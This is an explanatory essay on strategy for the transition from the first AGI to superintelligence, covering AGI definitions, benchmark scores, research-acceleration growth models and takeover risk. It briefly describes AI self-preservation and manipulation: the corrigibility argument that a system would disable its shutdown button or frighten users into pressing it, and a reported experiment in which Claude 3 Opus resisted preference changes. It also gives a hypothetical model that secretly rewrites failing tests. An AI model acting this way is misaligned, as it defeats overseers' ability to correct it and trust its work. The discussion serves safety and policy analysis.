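# Strategy for the period after the first convincing artificial general intelligence

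## What is the period after the first AGI, and when does it begin?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches capable people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms large organisations of human experts across nearly all of them. The transition period runs from the first AI widely accepted as AGI until superintelligence arrives or progress comes to a stable halt short of it. AI strategists treat this as a separate period because they expect some choices to stay open only while it lasts: how fast to build stronger systems, which work to give them, and who controls them.

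Much also depends on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. A system can be capable but badly aligned. For example, a model might write excellent software but secretly rewrite the test whenever its program fails. A more capable version might hide the rewriting better rather than stop.

The period begins and ends at very different levels of capability. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, places AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It compares superintelligence (the "ASI" of the title) with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat such a group on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The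 report specifies 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, and a large enough group with modern tools could in principle build a superintelligence to do the task for them. A system that equalled human experts in every field but never exceeded them would fall between the two definitions.

### Huang, Marcus and three tests

OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought the company had reached AGI, but left readers to decide for themselves. On 6 September, Jensen Huang wrote without qualification on X that "AGI has arrived." Huang runs Nvidia, which sold OpenAI the chips for training Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he gave no definition. Hours after the post, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent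 critic of the industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus calling the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. He clearly did, since Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. That doesn't make him wrong, however, and the complaint about definitions is stronger. In March, Huang had accepted a definition from the podcaster Lex Fridman, under which AI counts as AGI once it can start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI," and added that Fridman had not required the company to keep its value. The September post did not include Fridman's criterion. Whether Huang was right depends on which of three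 commonly used tests one applies.

**Matching people on tasks.** This is the DeepMind test, and the models of late 2026 do best on it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, and before Astra the leading models scored about 1% on it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By the middle of November ARC Prize was listing 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Even so, the foundation declined to call Astra AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet",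 as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That seems fair, because working out the rules of strange games is only one important ability, and "most cognitive tasks" covers many others.

**Doing economically valuable work.** OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Hanna and Bender (2025) quote this definition in *The Myth of AGI* in order to attack it. Nobody has shown a model that meets this standard. For *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Roytburg (2026) asked technology analyst Gil Luria about Huang's own criterion, building a billion-dollar company. Luria thought Astra could do this in theory, but called it "a hypothetical" until someone sees a business that one person built with a model, or that an agent built alone.

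The economist Basil Halperin proposed looking at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can charge more. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real rates. Some heads of AI companies talk of growth of 10% or more, which implies real rates near 10%. Rates had risen three to four points since 2021 but were still far below that. This is decent evidence about what investors believe but weaker evidence about what the machines can do. Investors can be slow, and firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, so a system could pass the charter's test in a laboratory well before bond prices reflected it. Halperin also used GPT-5.6 to move old playlists from one music service to another. The model finished the job, but he had to supervise it for three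 hours. GPT-5.6 is older than Astra, so the anecdote shows what "highly autonomous" requires more than it shows what the newest systems lack.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures this with a fixed list of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' best-tested account of how human mental abilities fit together. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and only a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with the worst deficits in long-term memory storage, which is roughly the capacity to keep learning from experience. A system that was perfect in the other nine abilities but could store no new memories would score 90% and would not count as AGI.

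GPT-5 is the latest model with a published score. Astra would surely score higher, but probably not 100%, because according to Forrester it doesn't retain what it learns after a session ends.

Marcus co-authored that definition with many others, but in the September argument he relied instead on a list of ten achievements he drew up for a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Forrester objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI. The objection holds for the screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could write, but not for laughing at the right moments in a film.

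Forrester judges that AGI is here and "just barely competent", based on criteria it published in August 2025. To meet the first stage of those criteria, a system must carry out linked tasks over several days, notice gaps in its own knowledge and refine its actions through self-critique. But it only has to be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. These two allowances give up most of what "general" and "autonomous" mean in the other definitions, which makes it much easier to announce that AGI has arrived.

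So late-2026 models come close to meeting the definition based on tasks, fall well short of the one based on work, and probably don't meet the one based on a list. These mixed results fit Hanna and Bender's argument that the term has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the people who offer them. The September episode supports their view of the term, but the abilities it refers to are not necessarily as vague, since ARC Prize and Huang disagreed about the word while looking at the same scores.

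### A point on a continuum

One response is to stop looking for a threshold. Genewein and colleagues think of intelligence as a continuous quantity, and they borrow a formal measure for it from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the report's co-authors. In symbols, the score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every task μ that a computer could pose, V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect on that task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) makes simple tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, and the DeepMind researchers do not mean it literally. They use it to fix the shape of the scale. At the top sits a theoretical agent called AIXI, which maximises the score by definition and which no physical computer could run. The median person is somewhere far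 below, and nothing in the formula marks the spot.

OpenAI took the same view in 2023, in a statement called *Planning for AGI and beyond*: "The first AGI will be just a point along the continuum of intelligence." The company thought progress would probably continue from there, perhaps for a long time at the pace of the previous decade. It preferred a gradual transition because that would give people and institutions time to adapt. (The same statement describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is not the charter's definition. Brockman used this looser one in September 2026.)

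Progress along a continuum can still be fast in places. According to OpenAI's statement, major changes might come surprisingly quickly if AI speeds up its own development. How quickly they come affects the length of the period, not its start. But the continuum view rules out a natural dividing line that a good enough test would find.

For practical purposes people still want to cut the line somewhere, and *Four Phases of AGI*, an essay written for policymakers, makes three cuts:

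- **Below-human AGI** is competent across many tasks but worse than people on average. The essay put the chatbots of its day here.
- **Human-level AGI** can carry out a wide range of the valuable tasks that people do, though not necessarily all of them.
- **Moderately superhuman AGI** regularly does things no human could, and people would have a fighting chance against it in a conflict.
- **Superintelligent AGI** would win such a conflict.

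The transition period covers the two middle phases. The essay compares them to bands in the spectrum of light, which have blurred edges and very different widths. Visible light is only a small part of the spectrum, and if the human-level phase is just as narrow, it could end before people agree that it has begun.

The essay defines its upper boundary by power, while Genewein and colleagues define theirs by task performance. I don't expect the two boundaries to match exactly.

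A system that could outthink every research institute might have no money, factories or weapons, and could be less dangerous than a weaker system to which people had already given all three. The phases are more useful for explaining why people talk past one another. People who expect progress to stop below human level will worry about biased software, those who expect it to stop at human level will worry about jobs, and those who expect it not to stop will worry about losing control.

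### Uneven ability

A single scale also hides that AI systems are much better than people at some things and worse at others. Researchers call this profile "jagged", and it matters for dating the period.

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), measured models' weaknesses with 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that have no steam. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The same five averaged 85.8% under a harder standard, which required a model to get all four variants right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers.

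The exam does not show that people are more consistent than the best models. The team kept only questions that at least one model from earlier in 2026 had already got wrong, and dropped any family if fewer than three of four human testers could solve its original question. Both filters bias the exam against models. Even so, the human testers got 90.8% of the surviving original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try score. Nobody asked them to repeat the exercise 16 times. If mistakes were independent, a person with a 90.8% chance on each question would get four different ones right in a row only about 68% of the time.

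It does show that the types of question people found harder tended to be the ones models found easier, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, while models struggled with counting objects and reading text in images, which are among the easiest tasks for people.

This makes the start of the period depend on whether one judges a system by its average performance or by its worst subject. AGI comes much earlier by the average than it does if one waits until the system stops making childish mistakes, and by then its best abilities will have had years to improve further. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks when it qualifies.

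### Cyborg periods

If AI gains abilities unevenly, the world may go through many transitions instead of one. One scheme divides the history of each field into three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, which is at most a helpful tool. In the "cyborg period", people and AI have different strengths, and mixed teams beat either alone. In the AI period, human help adds nothing or makes the results worse. Chess and Go have gone through all three stages. Some fields may never reach the last stage, and others may skip the middle one.

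Mathematics has moved through the scheme very fast. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859, that he had found with the company's model, Claude. He described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported that month in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. They worked as a mixed team, and the balance shifted during the project. In computer science the human share has sometimes been even smaller. Anthropic reported in October, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, that an internal model had, with no human input, found the core of a result refuting a central hypothesis of the field.

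Mathematics therefore looks close to the end of its cyborg period for finding proofs, but that period may last longer for choosing which questions are worth asking and explaining the answers to other people. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, which gives a model fast and reliable feedback on its proofs but very little on whether a question is worth asking or an explanation is clear.

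The transition is much slower in company management. Executives use AI for drafting, analysis and code, but as Luria pointed out, nobody has yet seen an agent build a large business alone. According to Forrester, current models do not negotiate trade-offs, adapt to someone's preferences over months or build up the shared context that a colleague has, and a manager's job consists largely of these things. Feedback is also poor, because a strategy can take years to fail, and even then people argue about why. By this reckoning, management is somewhere near the beginning of its cyborg period, while another occupation has almost completed the transition.

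The order in which fields cross could matter as much as the dates. If AI takes over AI research before it is much help with alignment research, capabilities will advance faster than the means to control them. If it first becomes good at helping people negotiate and verify agreements, governments might be better able to manage what follows. People may also have the most influence during the cyborg periods, because a team of people and AI is more powerful than people were before, and people still steer it.

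### What "convincing" means

None of this gives a date when the technology becomes AGI. For politics, the date that matters is when enough people with power believe it has. In that sense, "convincing" describes a social fact, which, like the value of a banknote, holds because people act as if it does. No regulator certifies AGI, so recognition depends on the separate judgments of companies, researchers, investors and officials.

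A company may have a qualifying system for months before outsiders see it, in which case the world loses part of the period without knowing it has begun. A chief executive may also announce AGI too early, and repeated false alarms could make officials slower to respond to a real AGI. By Fortune's count, Huang had declared AGI twice before September.

Governments rarely spend money or political capital on a capability they do not believe in, so they need some kind of recognition before they act. But events in autumn 2026 suggest that the term "AGI" is not what moves them. On 29 September, 23 days after Huang's post, leading technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI. PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) reported the meeting alongside growing concern about models getting out of control and calls from researchers and lawmakers for stronger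 safeguards. The concern it described was about what the systems might do, regardless of what they were called. Trump responded that the United States had to keep its lead over China.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar case on the same day as Huang's post, in an essay that The Next Web summarised. He argued that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. Huang responded to the same model by promising 400,000 more chips. The two men disagreed sharply about what to do next without first settling whether Astra was AGI, and governments can do the same. As of December 2026, the most defensible reading is that the transition has begun in a few fields, mathematics above all, but that the general recognition that would mark its start for everyone else is still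 incomplete.

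## Why might this period matter more than the moment of creation?

Suppose that recognition does become general, and companies, voters and governments agree that AGI exists. Its arrival would look like the decisive event. Some AI strategists expect the years after it to matter more, and their case has five premises:

1. The first AGI will not be the most powerful AI that ever exists.
2. Its owners can run many copies, which adds a vast new workforce to the world.
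3. What that workforce does shapes the systems that come after it.
4. Some of the results will be permanent.
5. People still hold real power while this happens.

If nothing in the period were permanent, it would be turbulent, but later generations could repair the damage. If people had already lost their power, the period could still settle the future, but planning for it would be pointless.

### Human level is not a ceiling

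In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared AI progress to a train that "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". He credited the mathematician I. J. Good with perhaps the earliest version of the argument, from 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion".

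However, Good's machine is far ahead of everyone from the start, while the first AGI need only match capable people, most of whom could not design a better AI. His argument therefore does not settle whether progress would continue from the first AGI to his machine. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives reasons to think it would. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Evolution could not easily enlarge the human brain, because too wide a birth canal would interfere with walking, but an engineer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as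 many chips.

Go suits machines unusually well, since a program can play against itself millions of times and every game has a clear result. The hardware comparison is more general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research institute Forethought, makes a point that is also more general. It very roughly estimates that language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people do, which leaves a lot of room for improvement without new chips. None of this guarantees steady progress, but a permanent stop at human level would be an odd coincidence unless governments imposed one. It is also unclear what counts as human level, since the models of late 2026 beat the median human tester at unfamiliar games but still misread photographs.

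### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse also made the best-known estimate of what the new workforce could do. They think AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers it would take to contribute as much, and they extrapolate from the trends of early 2025.

The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about four cents. The computing power available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends multiplied the number of copies that could be run by about 25 each year. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year, so AI effort was growing about 600 times faster (2,400% against 4%).

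One suggested starting point is perhaps 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts. If their number grew 25-fold a year, they would outnumber the world's ten million or so human researchers in about 17 months. Even at fivefold annual growth, it would take less than three years.

To turn research effort into technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from growth economics:

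growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. λ is set at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. β is set at 2.4 because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. When S grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4). To make a hundred years of progress at that rate in ten years, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold, or roughly double every year.

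The conservative scenario easily exceeds this threshold. In it, the largest training runs have stopped growing and AI does not start a feedback loop of improving its own software, but research effort still grows fivefold a year. Over ten years, that is a ten-million-fold increase, which, by the formula, equals more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace.

The obvious objection is that research involves more than thinking. Someone has to build the laboratory, run the experiment and wait for the result, and a drug trial can't finish before the patients have had time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse give three replies:

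- Progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply a century's worth even if medicine stood still.
- With so much thinking available, laboratories could plan each experiment far better, and investors would have strong reasons to pay for more equipment and eventually robots.
- Developers can train AI specifically for research, whereas human brains evolved for something else.

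The reply about averages is the weakest. The twentieth century was disruptive because of antibiotics, tractors and atomic bombs as well as theorems, and a century of progress in mathematics alone would feel very different. The Riemann hypothesis proof fits the paper's forecast that fields which need few experiments will speed up most, but it gives little evidence about drug development. If ideas accumulate only with the logarithm of research effort, then ten million times the effort raises the growth rate from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, which is still a thirteenfold speed-up. But that calculation leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, and the paper concedes in a footnote that the case is no longer clear once this is included.

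Counting copies of an AI researcher can overstate or understate how much they contribute. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves proposed by four strong players. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the game to argue that their 25-fold figure is too low, because it leaves out improvements in the quality of each AI researcher. The game also suggests that a million copies of a mediocre researcher might add surprisingly little.

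The case for this period's importance does not depend on fitting a full century of progress into a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The Manhattan Project would start three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Even if progress sped up only threefold, the crisis would have lasted little more than four days. People, courts, elections and the notice periods for official meetings would not speed up with the machines.

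### What the workforce does

Chips that run AI researchers on one project are not available for another. A company could assign most of its AI researchers to building a stronger model, or it could assign many of them to alignment, defences against new weapons, or ways for rival states to check that each is keeping an agreement. If nearly all of them work on capabilities, the next system will arrive sooner and its developers will understand it less well.

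*The current bottleneck is political will* reports a tentative estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the risk of an AI takeover is about 45% if there is little political will to prevent one (his "Plan D") and about 7% if there is a great deal ("Plan A"). Part of the reduction comes from having more time to apply technical safety work. Greenblatt has since revised the difference downwards. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but even a reduction half as large would mean that a lot depends on how people manage the arrival of stronger systems. The estimate also assumes that the safety work is effective, which is doubtful if the AI systems doing it are badly aligned.

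Some results would be hard to undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse list decisions about who owns resources in space, what rights digital beings have and who controls superintelligence. The last is the most convincing example, because a ruler who controlled superintelligence might have no rival able to take that control away. Governments could in principle renegotiate a bad treaty about asteroids, but the argument holds if even one result is permanent.

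### Power and the motive to use it

In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* (2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that governments can usefully discuss superintelligence only after companies have deployed AGI widely. He assumes that some years will then pass before superintelligence arrives. Advanced AI needs huge amounts of computing power and electricity and is difficult to hide, so states could use those years to decide how developers build superintelligence, who builds it, or whether anyone does.

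Leicht puts the opportunity so late for two reasons. First, politicians will not back large enough measures until AI has visibly changed their voters' lives. Second, nobody can write sensible rules for a technology before its general shape is clear, so he thinks most of the specific superintelligence policies proposed in 2025 would miss the point.

Leicht also fears that the disruption that makes governments listen will make them act badly. Office workers in every region, many of them wealthy and politically active, could lose their jobs and demand unsustainable welfare schemes or a crackdown on AI. Countries without access to the best systems could fall behind, and some might attack a rival before it pulls further ahead. (His precedents include Japan and Russia in 1904 and Germany in 1914.) Officials who do not understand the technology would have to respond to all this at once, with too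 many warnings to tell which ones mattered. He compares the moment to pouring the concrete for a dam. Engineers at Vajont in Italy, under pressure to keep an economic boom going, ignored early warnings, and the disaster killed thousands of people.

Leicht wants to prepare the conditions for good decisions now and make the decisions later. He recommends research on jobs that involves unions and political parties, wider international access to AI, and more technical knowledge inside governments.

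"Only after deployment" now looks too strong. In a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht himself said that parts of the US government were starting to recognize what AI meant for cybersecurity. One alarming ability was enough to get some officials' attention, well before any mass replacement of office workers.

Waiting for deployment could also mean waiting too long. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs to AI that clearly outclasses the most brilliant people in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that it takes less than a year, 50% less than four years and 75% less than ten. He expects human-level AI to take longer than that to finish spreading through the economy, so superhuman AI would probably arrive first. Leicht could answer that voters will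 react long before AI has finished spreading. He would probably be right, but governments would still have less time than his essay suggests.

How much power people keep also depends on the speed of takeoff. Owen Cotton-Barratt and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argue that a slow takeoff would probably leave many parties with AGI, because its makers would license copies and competitors would have time to catch up. This would keep the balance of power closer to the existing one in the short term. After a fast takeoff, only the board of a single company might still have real power.

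### The case that creation decides everything

Bostrom's 2014 book instead places nearly all of the important work before the intelligence explosion starts. Gorillas now depend more on human choices than on their own, and people would depend in the same way on a superintelligence. Our advantage, in Bostrom's words, is that "we get to make the first move", so the task is to set up initial conditions that let people survive the explosion.

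The moment of creation would matter more than the period after it only if the first system's goals carry forward into everything that follows, or if growth is too fast for anyone to intervene.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argue that most goals are easier to achieve if nobody changes them. A system whose goal is to make as many titanium cubes as possible will make fewer if its developers give it another goal, so a capable version would try to stop them. The argument appears in material that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints part of that material. (A corrigible system is one that lets its developers correct it.)

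They show how hard it is to design an exception. Let U1 be a score for following instructions and U2 a score for shutting down cleanly, and add a button that switches the system from one to the other. While the system maximises U1, it does better if nobody presses the button, so it has a reason to disable it. A programmer might therefore combine the scores:

V = U1 if nobody has pressed the button, and U2 if somebody has

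The system now has no reason to remove the button, but it has a reason to influence whether anyone presses it. If shutting down would earn a higher score than carrying on, the system gains by frightening the user into pressing the button. The programmer can rescale U1 and U2 so that the system expects the same score either way, but this balance lasts only until the next setback makes instructions harder to follow. MIRI ran workshops on the problem with mathematicians, but nobody found a good solution.

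This is a strong result about machines that maximise a fixed score. Whether training produces such machines is an empirical question. Yudkowsky and Soares point to a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences, which is evidence that the tendency can appear in trained models. But a system that resists changes to its own goals may still fail to pass them on. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, an AGI of roughly human ability could not reliably align its successors either. Its goals might not outlast it, and a later system's goals would decide the outcome.

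In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues that people get one real try at superintelligence even if AI improves gradually. In the same way, Germany's army crossed the French border one battalion after another in 1940, and France still had no chance to rebuild its defences. Every safety experiment uses an AI too weak to kill everyone, but the lessons have to hold for one that could. NASA tested the Mars Observer spacecraft on the ground and understood the physics, but still lost it three days before it was due to enter orbit. A plan for correcting errors doesn't remove the danger either. Engineers could send new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars until an update meant for the battery overwrote the code that pointed the antenna.

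One reader replied that the people Yudkowsky criticises already accept that there is a first critical try. They disagree about how much we can learn beforehand from weaker systems, a question of degree that his examples can't settle. This seems right. The critical try also comes with superintelligence, not with the first AGI. If years separate the two, Yudkowsky's argument makes those years more important, because they are the last chance to prepare or stop.

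MIRI expects the gap to be short, and its research leaders put the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response above 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore propose a treaty of unlimited duration, as Bostrom notes. They think the time to act is before anyone builds AGI.

Ord doubts that AI will improve itself at runaway speed. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin reports that Ord contrasts an older scenario, in which one program rewrites its own code too quickly for anyone to intervene, with the actual loop, in which thousands of researchers and AI systems work together and AI takes over the coding first. Coding may not be what limits research, since someone also has to choose the experiments and spot the conceptual problems. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible enough to prepare for. Bostrom's view has also changed. Under many of the assumptions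 in his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly, which puts a crucial decision inside the transition period.

### The point of no return

The decisive time might also come earlier than AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defines the point of no return as the day when people who want to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He gives three examples of how this could happen while people still appeared to be in charge:

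- A superhuman AI is still in confinement, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals will soon release their own.
- Weak, specialised AIs are making so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow their development or keep them out of powerful positions.
- AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government can take the risks seriously.

Only the confined superhuman system requires AGI. The other two situations could come about with weaker technology.

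A critic objected that any such day depends on what people can do about the problem. For example, the last moment a net can stop a dropped ball depends on the strength of the net. Influence over the future might also fade over decades rather than disappear on a single day. Kokotajlo agreed that the day depends on which group is meant and how much influence it currently has, and said he had never meant otherwise.

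The objection makes his idea more useful because it gives each measure its own deadline. Suppose superintelligence arrives four years after AGI, which is Alexander's median. Work on a law that takes two years to pass and enforce could begin after AGI arrives, but work on a treaty that takes five would have to begin at least a year before. So Kokotajlo and Leicht can both be right, about different measures. A politician who waits for AGI to create public support may have enough time for the law but not for the treaty.

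### What comes first

AGI may also arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three possible paths, each of which calls for different preparation.

| Path | The world when AGI arrives | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | Much like the world of 2025, until a sudden breakthrough | Automated safety research and a coordinated slowdown |
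| Turbocharged economy | Richer and more used to AI agents, but with mass redundancies and perhaps new people in power | Legal and technical rules for human-level agents, and a healthy balance of power |
| Epistemics first | AI is part of how people find information, make decisions and cooperate | Ambitious international coordination, and safeguards against manipulation |

Forethought thinks that people who plan only for AGI are implicitly betting on the silent path. It considers this a poor bet, because technology rarely advances in one large jump and the systems of 2025 already seemed close to causing big changes. It also thinks that later generations can work on later problems, while only people alive before the first transformation can influence how that one goes. They might also change the order of the transformations, for example by speeding up tools that help people reason and negotiate.

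Better tools would not necessarily make the later stages safer. A reader replying to *The first type of transformative AI?* pointed out that an authoritarian government with early access to better strategic advice could use it to entrench itself, perhaps without the public learning that the technology existed.

By December 2026 the world did not fit neatly into any of the three paths. There was no sign in real interest rates that investors expected a turbocharged economy. But AI had transformed mathematics, and its effects on cybersecurity had reached government, so the approach to AGI was not silent. This supports Forethought's general point that other changes come first, but not its hunch that changes in reasoning and coordination will lead.

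### Evidence that would separate these views

Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book identified three open questions on which their case depends: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman systems. The third concerns the transition period, whose length matters most. If superintelligence follows within months, few legislatures will pass a law in time, and society will have to rely on whatever developers built into the first system. Bostrom's 2014 emphasis would then be correct in practice.

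Developers can already test how well lessons from one generation of models carry over to the next. They could take an alignment method that works on one generation, predict in writing how it will perform on the next, and publish the result. Repeated surprises would strengthen Yudkowsky's case for stopping. Accurate predictions would strengthen the case for continuing and learning from each generation, although they could not include a test on the first system able to overpower everyone. Researchers could also check whether a model that helps to train its successor passes on aims that the developers tried to remove. If it does, and retraining fails to remove them, then the first system's goals matter much more than the difficulty of alignment would suggest.

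Governments could test their power by ordering a company to suspend a training run and checking whether it complied. A state that can't enforce and verify such an order before AGI is unlikely to find it easier once its economy depends on the technology. Repeated failures would suggest that Kokotajlo's point of no return is close or already past.

Until such evidence exists, how long a measure takes to prepare is a better guide to when to start than a guess about which theorist is right. A halt, a slowdown and a treaty would all need inspectors who understand data centres. Training them could take years, so governments have reason to begin training them before AGI arrives. Detailed rules for the behaviour of particular AGI systems can wait until someone has examined one.

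## How long could the period last?

Scott Alexander's estimates of the gap between AGI and superintelligence ran from under a year to more than ten years. Much of the uncertainty is about automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test new AI systems. The period could end within months if each new system speeds up this research enough, or last decades if the research runs into limits early.

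### The feedback loop

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI agents, describes the chain of jobs involved in improving an AI model. Someone designs an improvement, writes tests to judge it, builds the software to try it at scale, catches the bugs and merges what works into the main training run. A failure at any stage can hold up all the others.

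Suppose that AI does every one of these jobs. The loop then runs as follows:

1. AI researchers find a better way to train models.
2. The company uses it to build a model that is cleverer, or equally clever but cheaper to run.
3. The same chips can now run better researchers, or more of them.
4. Those researchers look for the next improvement, which is harder to find because the easy ones are gone.

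The loop speeds up if the gain in step 3 outweighs the difficulty in step 4. Human research lacks step 3, because a better algorithm does not produce more human researchers. Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and many colleagues, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, make this point in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 GovAI paper. They write that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that copying AI systems could add the equivalent of millions more.

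### A model of the loop

The standard model adapts the growth formula that MacAskill and Moorhouse used for technology in general. Let S be the quality of AI software, so that when S doubles, the same chips do twice as much. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, research effort rises in proportion to S. The model keeps the formula's two parameters, λ for the returns to research effort and β for how fast ideas get harder to find:

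growth rate of S = k · S^λ · S^(−β) = k · S^(λ−β)

Here k is a constant that sets the initial speed. Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes four months.

| λ−β | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | First twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.1 months | 30 months | 45 months |
| 0 | 4 months | 40 months | 80 months |
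| −0.1 | 7.5 months | 56 months | 167 months |

With λ−β at 0.1, each doubling is about 7% shorter than the last, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings within five years. This is hyperbolic growth, the mathematical origin of the word "singularity". Nothing physical can grow forever, and Genewein and colleagues expect friction to bend the curve into an S shape long before growth becomes infinite, but nobody knows where the bend would come.

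The last column matters because nobody knows how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence. Twenty doublings are a millionfold improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) grew 100,000-fold to a millionfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, not counting improvements made after the main training. If the step from AGI to superintelligence were about as large, a small difference in λ−β would determine whether the period lasted under four years or nearly fourteen.

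A software loop that needs 30 months for ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, is only slightly faster than what companies manage today with ever more chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute already grows about tenfold a year. They multiply factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, then round down. At that pace, a thousandfold improvement takes three years.

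The loop can compress years of progress into months only with a larger exponent or a shorter first doubling. With λ−β at 0.5, ten doublings would take about 13 months. With λ−β at 0 and a first doubling of one month, they would take ten months. So showing that the loop accelerates is not enough to show that the period will be short.

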